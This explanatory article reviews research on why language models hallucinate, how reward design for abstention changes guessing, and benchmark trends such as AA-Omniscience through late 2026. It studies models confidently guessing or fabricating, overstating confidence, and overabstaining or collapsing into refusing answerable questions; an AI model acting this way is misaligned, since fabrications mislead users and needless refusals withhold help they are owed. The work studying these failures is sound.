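The SimpleQA experiments involve no training. They show which model or method would rank higher under a given score, but not that developers use that score to choose between them, or that doing so causes models to guess. OpenAI's summary of the preprint says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and claims only that they encourage guessing.

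A direct test would be to train a model, select one of its intermediate versions by accuracy and one by a score that penalizes errors, and compare how often the two guess. Neither version of the paper reports such a test. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in practice optimize benchmark scores throughout model development, citing what companies publish. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, includes results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has reported results on the same tests. This shows that companies care about these scores, but not how they would choose between slightly higher accuracy and far fewer errors.

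At least once, OpenAI released a more cautious model despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, when GPT-5-mini followed o4-mini. The four-model experiment also suggests that companies have made different choices. With the closed rubric, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about 33%. Both companies face the same public leaderboards, so leaderboards alone can't explain how often a model guesses. But these figures are also consistent with leaderboards pushing every company to allow more guessing than it otherwise would.

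All the researchers except Vempala, who declares no competing interests, work or have worked at OpenAI. OpenAI sells language models, and this theory places much of the responsibility for the models' errors on benchmarks, many of which other organizations created. That doesn't affect the proof or the survey, which anyone can check. But the paper doesn't report how OpenAI chose between versions of its own models, which OpenAI presumably knows and which would be the most direct evidence for the claim about developers.

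### When the test is the reward

Ravikumar, who also wants benchmarks to give credit for abstaining, distinguishes between using a score to choose among finished models and using it as a reward during training. The second happens in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a model attempts a math or programming problem, a program checks the result, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a point. If only right answers earn points, this training favors guessing even if nobody looks at a leaderboard.

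*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested this by training four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 problems from mathematics competitions. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. But only a correct answer earned the reward, so replying "I don't know" scored 0, the same as a wrong answer.

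They then gave the models questions that have no answer. One was a competition problem about consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, with the starting point removed. After the usual training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it. Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. One set was not about mathematics and included questions such as where all aliens are located. After training, three of the models declined at most 9% of the questions in any set.

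This is much closer to a causal test than anything in the Nature paper, because it compares the same models before and after training. The reward also seems to matter more than the extra training itself, since three of the four models declined far more often when some of the training problems were unanswerable and the models were rewarded for declining them. But the models are small, and they seldom declined even before training. The test also counted only the exact words "I don't know" as declining, so a model that explained what was missing without using those words was counted as having answered. Spotting a missing condition in a math problem is also a different task from recognizing that one doesn't know somebody's birthday.

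Ravikumar cites two other studies with similar findings. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on 20 sets of questions and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24%, though across only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to try to use tools they didn't have, even though the training involved no tools. They saw the same effect from just switching a model into its reasoning mode with a prompt. Rewarding right answers may therefore not be the only cause, and long reasoning may itself lead a model to give an answer it can't support.

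These findings support the idea that right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to guess, but they locate the problem in the rewards that developers choose. The proposed change to benchmark scoring could affect training directly when benchmark problems also serve as training data, as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K did in the study by Yin and colleagues. Otherwise, developers could continue to reward only right answers in training even if every leaderboard adopted open rubrics.

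### Unfamiliar facts and human raters

Guessing can also arise from training that doesn't use a score. Developers often fine-tune a model on sample answers written by people, and some of those answers contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. This may teach the model a general habit of stating things it has no basis for. OpenAI's preprint cites a study by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on new information can at first reduce hallucination but later increases it. If this is an important cause, giving credit for abstentions on benchmarks would not remove it, though it might persuade developers to choose their sample answers more carefully.

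Training on human preferences may also encourage hallucination. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Mohsin and colleagues argue that if the reward model favors long and confident responses over accurate ones, the assistant will learn to produce detailed fabrications. This would explain why assistants sound so sure of their guesses. Accuracy grading doesn't explain that, because a multiple-choice test doesn't score tone, though people may be influenced by it. But the argument depends on the reward model having this bias, and the preprint cites evidence that training on human feedback has reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Both effects could be real, since raters may well penalize falsehoods they recognize and reward the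 ones they don't.

Whatever the cause, some models guess even when they have information that should stop them. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. This comparison predicted whether the model would answer or abstain about 98% of the time.

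Given a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more toward answering the answerable one about 81% of the time on average, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues found that the parts of the models that favor answering tend to act in the earlier layers, while the parts that favor abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

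We would expect this pattern if training had rewarded answering over abstaining, but fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts or on confident-sounding answers that people preferred could presumably produce it too. All ten models had already been post-trained, so we can't separate these causes using this study. Repeating the measurement on a base model and then after each stage of its post-training would show when the preference for answering appears.

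## Do models stop guessing when training rewards abstention?

If models learn to guess because training rewards only right answers, then scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer should teach them to stop guessing. Since 2025, several groups have tested this on open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, the models abstained more and made fewer errors. But they often also stopped answering some questions they could have answered correctly, and in a few cases they stopped answering altogether.

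### A reward with three values

The simplest change is to give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer, and some number r in between for abstaining. The confidence threshold for answering is then (1 + r)/2. An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, which is better than abstaining if r is 0, but worse if r is 0.3.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used this reward to train two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. They trained on about 8,000 multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four answer choices and an added "I don't know" option. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on new questions.

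| Reward for abstaining (r) | Confidence threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

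Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. At a reward of −0.5 they never abstained, which makes sense because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right and so scores no worse on average than abstaining.

Qwen's abstentions at 0.3 were also somewhat selective. It gave 62% fewer wrong answers than the untrained model but only 27% fewer right ones. At 0, its share of right answers fell by almost ten percentage points, while its errors hardly changed. The test had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50% could easily be off by ten points, and the trend is more reliable than any single row.

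The same reward failed on competition mathematics, where the answers are open-ended. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of these problems, so there were almost no abstentions for the training to reinforce. After training, it never abstained, getting 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. With this added step and a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong.

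Jha and colleagues count this as a success because the untrained model had been wrong 54% of the time. But compared with the version that never abstained, the abstaining model's share of right answers was 31 percentage points lower, while its share of wrong answers was only 8 points lower. A user would be better off with the abstaining model only if an error did almost four times as much harm as a right answer did good.

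### Changing only what an abstention earns

A larger experiment better isolates the effect of the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions from the CRAG dataset, using the same learning algorithm with two different rewards. Both rewards gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one gave −1 for abstaining and the other gave 0.

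The algorithm has the model write several responses to each question, then reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, and that three of four responses are wrong and the fourth is "I don't know". If abstaining also earns −1, all four have the same score and the model learns nothing from them. If abstaining earns 0, the average is −0.75, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more likely. When the other three responses are right, the average is 0.75, so "I don't know" becomes less likely. A reward of 0 for abstaining can therefore teach the model to abstain on hard questions and answer easy ones.

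The next table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, averaged over four sets of questions. The models abstained on the rest. In half of the tests, they also received retrieved documents that might contain the answer.

| Model | Before training: right / wrong | Abstaining earns −1: right / wrong | Abstaining earns 0: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
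| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |

These results are good evidence for the incentive view. When abstaining earned no more than an error, the models almost never abstained. When it earned one point more, they abstained on 37% to 69% of questions and made less than half as many errors. On especially hard CRAG questions, which almost no method got right, Llama with documents abstained on 84.5% under the three-valued reward, but was wrong on nearly all of them when abstaining earned no more than an error.

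The three-valued reward also lowered the share of right answers by about 6 to 10 points compared with the accuracy-only reward. Wei and colleagues mostly compare the model trained with it to the untrained model, which makes the loss look smaller. But a developer who will train the model anyway has to choose between the two trained versions.

*KARL* (2026) reports worse results for the three-valued reward. In tests on versions of Llama and Qwen of the same sizes, the reward increased abstention but significantly reduced accuracy compared with the untrained models. The paper reports that training often drives models into an "abstention trap" early on, and proposes a reward that takes account of what the model knows. Wei and colleagues had tried a related idea, in which abstaining earned a full point on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it didn't improve on the plain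 three-valued reward. They suspect that the list of unknown questions became outdated as the model learned.

### Why a model may stop answering altogether

Granite stopped answering even though it could get almost half of the questions right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how this can happen.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability a and otherwise abstains. Training changes this tendency at a rate proportional to a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. Suppose also that most of the training questions are so hard that answering all of them would lose points on average. Training then lowers a on the hard questions, and because the model uses much of the same computation for every question, a also falls on the easy ones. Once a is close to zero, the model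 rarely answers, so training has few right answers to reinforce and the model keeps abstaining.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull back toward that model contains the same factor as the reward signal, a × (1 − a), so both disappear at the same point.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of trivia questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 new questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge. In a control experiment that removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter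 model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps, stayed low for about 6,000 steps, and then largely recovered.

The theory fits the results on the medical exam questions. Granite answered 47% of them correctly when it could not abstain. That is above the 37.5% threshold, where it kept answering, but below the 50% and 65% thresholds, where it mostly or entirely stopped. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, which is above every threshold, and it never collapsed into abstaining. But there were only eight runs, and Granite lost little reward by never answering. With 0.3 points for each abstention, it got 0.3 points per question, while the version trained with r = 0 would have earned 0.32.

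It is harder to explain why the models in TruthRL didn't collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on that training data. This seems doubtful for Qwen without documents, which got only 31% of the CRAG test questions right before training. It still answered about a third of them afterwards. Losing points on average may be necessary for a collapse but not sufficient.

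Che and colleagues also found that a common way of rescaling rewards, dividing each score by the spread of scores in its group, can change the penalty for errors without the developer noticing. If a group contains one wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, the rescaled scores are the same whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is 90% sure would then in effect be training it to answer when it is 50% sure.

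### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also learn to state how sure it is, and leave the decision about abstaining until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and use the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts of rain.

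If an answer is 60% likely to be right and the model's stated confidence is 90%, the reward is 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.27. With a stated confidence of 60%, the reward is 0.84 or −0.36, and the average is 0.36, the highest that any stated confidence can give.

Without the c at the start of the formula, only the Brier score would remain, and a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. With both terms, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. This would not hold if a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

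Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. The table shows accuracy and calibration error before and after training.

| Reward | Right on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Right on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
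|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But abstention also depends on right answers getting higher confidence than wrong ones. The model rewarded only for right answers was no better than chance at giving a random right HotpotQA answer more confidence than a random wrong one. The model trained with the confidence reward did so 69% of the time. A system could use these confidence scores to withhold the least certain answers, but it would still withhold many right answers and let many wrong ones through.

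Che and colleagues recommend this kind of training because it makes the model answer every question instead of abstaining. In their version, a right answer counts for twice as much as the Brier term, and the system applies a confidence threshold only after training. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, while its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But a simple classifier estimated the model's confidence from its internal state, so these runs don't show that confidence stated in words by a chatbot would work as well.

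### Do the gains carry over to other subjects?

Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG but also tested them on three other sets of factual questions. Without documents, Llama's errors fell from 49% to 31% on one set, from 54% to 19% on another, and from 65% to 16% on the third. Its share of right answers fell by no more than about two percentage points on any of them. Errors also fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 16.3% to 12.7%, while right answers rose slightly.

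Training a model to abstain on some questions can make it abstain on other questions that it could have answered. Wei and colleagues also tried an older method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to the training questions it can't answer. After this fine-tuning, one model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 83% to 2%, and the model abstained on 91% of the questions.

The benefit of the confidence reward carried over only partly to other tests. After training on HotpotQA, the calibration error on the six other tests was still 21 points, though this was less than half the error after training that rewarded only right answers. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an error of 25 points on five tests from other fields. Damani and colleagues call this level of error high.

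All of these tests have short answers that are easy to check, so they don't show whether a model that learned to abstain on trivia would also leave a doubtful claim out of a long report.

### Do models have the information they need to abstain?

Training can teach a model to abstain selectively only if some internal signal distinguishes what the model knows from what it doesn't. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how features, which are patterns of internal activity associated with particular content, influenced the first word of a reply.

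When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model said it had no record of him. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features associated with familiar people and known answers switched off the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

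When the researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

This also helps explain a real hallucination. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. The signal therefore seems to track familiarity with a name rather than knowledge of the particular fact. It is also only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

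Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already used a related method in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) and found that language models represent whether they recognize an entity.

In Anthropic's account, the model declines to answer by default, while Nguyen and colleagues found that answering tends to start with an advantage in ten smaller open models. The two studies used different models and different kinds of questions, so both could be right. To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each of the model's attention heads and other processing blocks. They tuned the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing every dial up and then while pushing them all down. The circuit consisted of the parts whose dials stayed in place despite the pushing, typically about 5% of the total.

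Strengthening the parts that favor abstaining, by up to three times, reduced answers to unanswerable questions by about a third. But the models also made the opposite mistake more often, declining 42% of answerable questions instead of 32%. Even with these parts at a thousand times their normal strength, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

Surprisingly, removing the parts that favor answering made the models more likely to answer and worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Those parts evidently carry some of the information the models need to abstain when they should.

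Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to read each circuit part's contribution separately. It decided correctly whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the models' own preferences, and it wrongly declined only 13% of answerable questions instead of 32%. It also improved decisions on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, by about 7 points on average. So these models contained useful information about when to abstain that their preferences didn't fully reflect. But the study covers only questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so the same signal might not reveal a wrong birthday.

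### Objections to abstention

In most of these experiments, rewarding abstention also lost right answers, but the number lost for each error avoided varied a lot. With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Qwen lost about one right answer on the medical questions for every error it avoided. Llama with documents avoided almost four errors for each right answer it lost, compared with the version trained only for accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. *Abstain-R1* (2026) points out that in medicine or law, people are more likely to trust and act on a fluent falsehood than on "I don't know".

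Wei Xing, the University of Sheffield lecturer who wrote the Live Science essay, expects users to leave ChatGPT if it abstains on 30% of their queries. His reason, as Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* summarizes it, is that users love a confident answer even if it turns out to be wrong.

This may well be true of some users, but the 30% figure is questionable. Live Science calls it a conservative estimate based on the OpenAI paper's analysis of uncertainty in training data. That analysis concerns rarely mentioned facts, but people also ask chatbots to rewrite emails and explain well-known ideas, and a model has much less reason to abstain on those tasks. One model released by OpenAI did abstain on half of a test, but the test was deliberately difficult, so the model wouldn't necessarily abstain as often on everyday requests.

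An abstention can also be more helpful than a bare "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* rewards a model for declining an unanswerable question, and adds a bonus if the model also gives a clarification that matches a reference in meaning. Most people would probably find it more useful to be asked where the letters PGGB came from than to be told about an invented fund. Another compromise is for the model to answer and state its confidence.

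Xing's other objection, about the computation needed to estimate confidence, assumes that a system must compare several possible responses to each query. That applies to methods that answer the same question repeatedly, but much less to a model that has learned to abstain or state its confidence in a single response. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model wrote an average of 249 tokens when it reasoned about its uncertainty, compared with 92 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. When prompted to state its confidence without that reasoning, it needed 113 tokens, and its calibration error was 9 points, compared with 37 for the other model. The classifier based on the commit-abstain circuit should need even less computation, because it runs before the model writes anything.

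The hardest objection to answer is that a model's stated confidence can be wrong. Che and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues, who found that stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Training can weaken this tendency but hasn't removed it. When Damani and colleagues asked their trained model the same question several times, it sometimes gave contradictory answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%, especially on subjects it hadn't trained on. A rule such as "answer only above 90%" protects users only if about nine in ten of the answers it lets through are right. On subjects outside its training, the model's stated confidence was off by 21 points on average.

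## Have hallucination rates fallen as models became more capable?

The experiments with abstention rewards used small open models. Checking whether commercial models also guess less than they used to requires a test that counts abstentions separately from errors and has been run on many models over time. AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, comes closest. The best score, on a scale from −100 to 100, rose from about 5 in November 2025 to 54 in November 2026. Leading models now recall far more facts than those of 2025, but only some have become more likely to abstain when they can't answer correctly.

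### How AA-Omniscience works

A program built on a language model writes the questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), using authoritative sources such as official documentation. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, ranging from taxation to Python libraries. To answer one of them correctly, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (24.8 million Btu per short ton).

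The program also rewrites or drops ambiguous questions. It narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer is a detail of one web page, not knowledge about programming. Finally, it tries the questions on leading models to make sure the test is hard enough.

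Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. They are told in the prompt that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, while "28.0" is incorrect.

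The net score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Abstentions and partially correct answers count as zero. Each error subtracts one point, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. A model that abstained on every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the paper.

The results don't measure how often chatbots hallucinate in everyday use. The questions are deliberately hard, so models fail on them more often than on most of what people ask. But the prompt encourages models to abstain, and users' prompts seldom do, so the same models may guess more often in ordinary conversation.

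### From 5 to 54 in a year

| Date | Version of the test | Model with the best net score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Later in November 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| 24 April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 |
| 5 September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Gemini 3 Pro became the fourth exception within days, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

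The score of 54 comes from version 1.1 of the test, a revision with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that were no longer difficult for leading models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, whereas the original paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

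Even so, the revision probably doesn't explain the rise from 44 to 54. Artificial Analysis says that most models score lower on the new version, as we would expect with the easy questions removed. Claude Fable 5.1, which was near the top of both tables, went from 43 to 46. That is only one model, and scores can move by a few points even without a new version. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 at its release and 16 a few months later. But both of these 3-point changes are smaller than the 10-point gain.

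Another worry is that companies may train their models on the published questions. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, 86 models scored almost the same on its new public questions as on its private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points, as we would expect if no company had seen the questions. If the public scores later rise above the private ones, that would suggest that companies have started training on the public questions.

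The record may already have changed, because the table of 1 November doesn't include two models released later that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' overall capability index with 65 points, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but not very wise.

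### Models that know more and models that guess less

The net score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, so it combines knowing facts with recognizing when one doesn't know them. We can separate these abilities using the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

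| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | About 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | About 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
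| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 (version 1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | About 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 (version 1.1) | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% |

All the percentages of wrong answers, and the hallucination rates marked "about", come from this kind of arithmetic, so rounding may put them off by a percentage point.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test. But it answered 37% of the questions incorrectly, and its net score was 13 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered slightly fewer questions correctly but guessed much less often. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post on arrowtsx.dev that cites Artificial Analysis, gives GPT-5.5's hallucination rate as 86%, which is consistent with the test results.

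Similarly, in November Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy in the table, at 68%, but made more than four times as many errors as Carbon. If errors are harmless, Fable 5.1 is ahead by 9 points, but Carbon is more useful once an error does a little more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Fable 5.1 also shows how a hallucination rate can rise while a model makes fewer errors. Out of every 100 questions, Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader a year earlier, failed to answer 64 correctly and gave a wrong answer to 31 of those, a hallucination rate of 48%. Fable 5.1 failed on only 32 and gave a wrong answer to 22 of them, a rate of 69%. A user of Fable 5.1 would therefore see fewer false statements, but the model was less likely to hold back when it didn't know. The change in the benchmark's version doesn't seem to explain the higher rate. In September, Artificial Analysis measured Fable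 5.1's accuracy on the old *AA-Omniscience* questions at 67%, which implies that 24% of its answers were wrong and that its hallucination rate was about 73%.

Conversely, some of the models with the lowest hallucination rates aren't especially capable. In March 2026, Grok 4.20 set a record low of 22% but trailed the leaders by 9 points on the overall index, as The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* noted. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September, 1%. Its name suggests about a billion parameters, and a model that small can't know many specialist facts, so it presumably abstained on nearly everything.

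A model with a low hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers than right ones. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, among the lowest of any model, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It answered about 22% incorrectly, which is 26% of the remaining 84%.

A larger model can also hallucinate more than a smaller one. In the figures that arrowtsx.dev collected in June 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with less than half as many parameters, had a rate of 28%. The site suggests that training on large amounts of factual text makes a model always give an answer, but a comparison of two models from different companies can't show that.

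### How reliable is the best model?

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on this test, and its main weakness was missing knowledge. For each question, a model scores one point less for abstaining than for answering correctly, and two points less for answering wrongly. Of the 46 points Carbon lacks, about 37 come from questions it didn't answer or answered only partially, and about 9 come from errors. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score as evidence that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts, which is true if reliability means knowing the answer.

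Carbon gave about 23 more right answers and 26 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than Claude 4.1 Opus did a year earlier. As far as we can compare the two versions, greater knowledge and fewer errors contributed about equally to the improvement.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a much lower rate than 11% and dates it to an update of 7 November. The figure may come from a mix-up with Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model that had a rate of 4% on 1 November. Artificial Analysis could also have revised Carbon's result in the following week, though Voss doesn't mention any change. A different denominator is a less likely explanation because it doesn't quite give 4.2%. Allowing for rounding, Carbon's wrong answers make up between 4.3% and 4.8% of all questions, and about 7% of its right and wrong answers together.

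Argon shows that a model can be restrained without being the most knowledgeable. It had the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but its net score wasn't among the top three, so that score was at most 46. Because Argon made so few errors, it must have answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points below Carbon.

### What web search changes

AA-Omniscience doesn't let models look things up, but people increasingly use models that can. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark, tests models with and without web search in three-turn conversations that start from 950 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and 30% with it. Because the model is the same in both cases, this is good evidence that search reduces hallucination but leaves many errors.

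HalluHard distinguishes between citing a source that doesn't exist and citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. Search should help more with invented sources, because the model can copy a real title from its results. To avoid unsupported claims, the model also has to read the source and represent it correctly.

Searching also requires some knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP, which in context clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and answer the wrong question.

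Figures from other sources are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, errors fell by 55% on a test with search and by 35% on a test of memory. The newer model may have used search better, but it was also more accurate from memory. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing agency, in which web retrieval combined with longer reasoning brought the hallucination rate down to 8.6%. That figure doesn't separate the effects of retrieval and reasoning. In the same study, a single instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9% without giving the model any new information.

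Invented academic references seem to have become rare. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarizes an analysis, reported by Nature, in which researchers gave 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 the original prompts for 50 widely cited quirks of language models. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after a publication first described them. Newer models almost never attributed information to sources that don't exist. The analysis appeared in a blog post and was not peer reviewed.

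Kalai and colleagues suggest that invented references come from poor models rather than missing data. If so, better models should invent fewer of them, which is consistent with this result.

But hallucinations can become more common overall even if newer models produce them less often. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, told Nature that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Voss reports a similar trend in law, where a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, compared with roughly 200 a year earlier. These counts don't measure a model's error rate, because they also depend on how many people use chatbots and how many of them check the output.

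Models can also misuse real references. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's November 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In tests with teams of experts, the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. These failings don't necessarily involve false statements, and checking only that the references exist would miss them.

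### Developers' own figures

The best-known example of hallucination getting worse is in OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The card includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures.

| Model | Accuracy on PersonQA | Hallucination rate on PersonQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (the older model) | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

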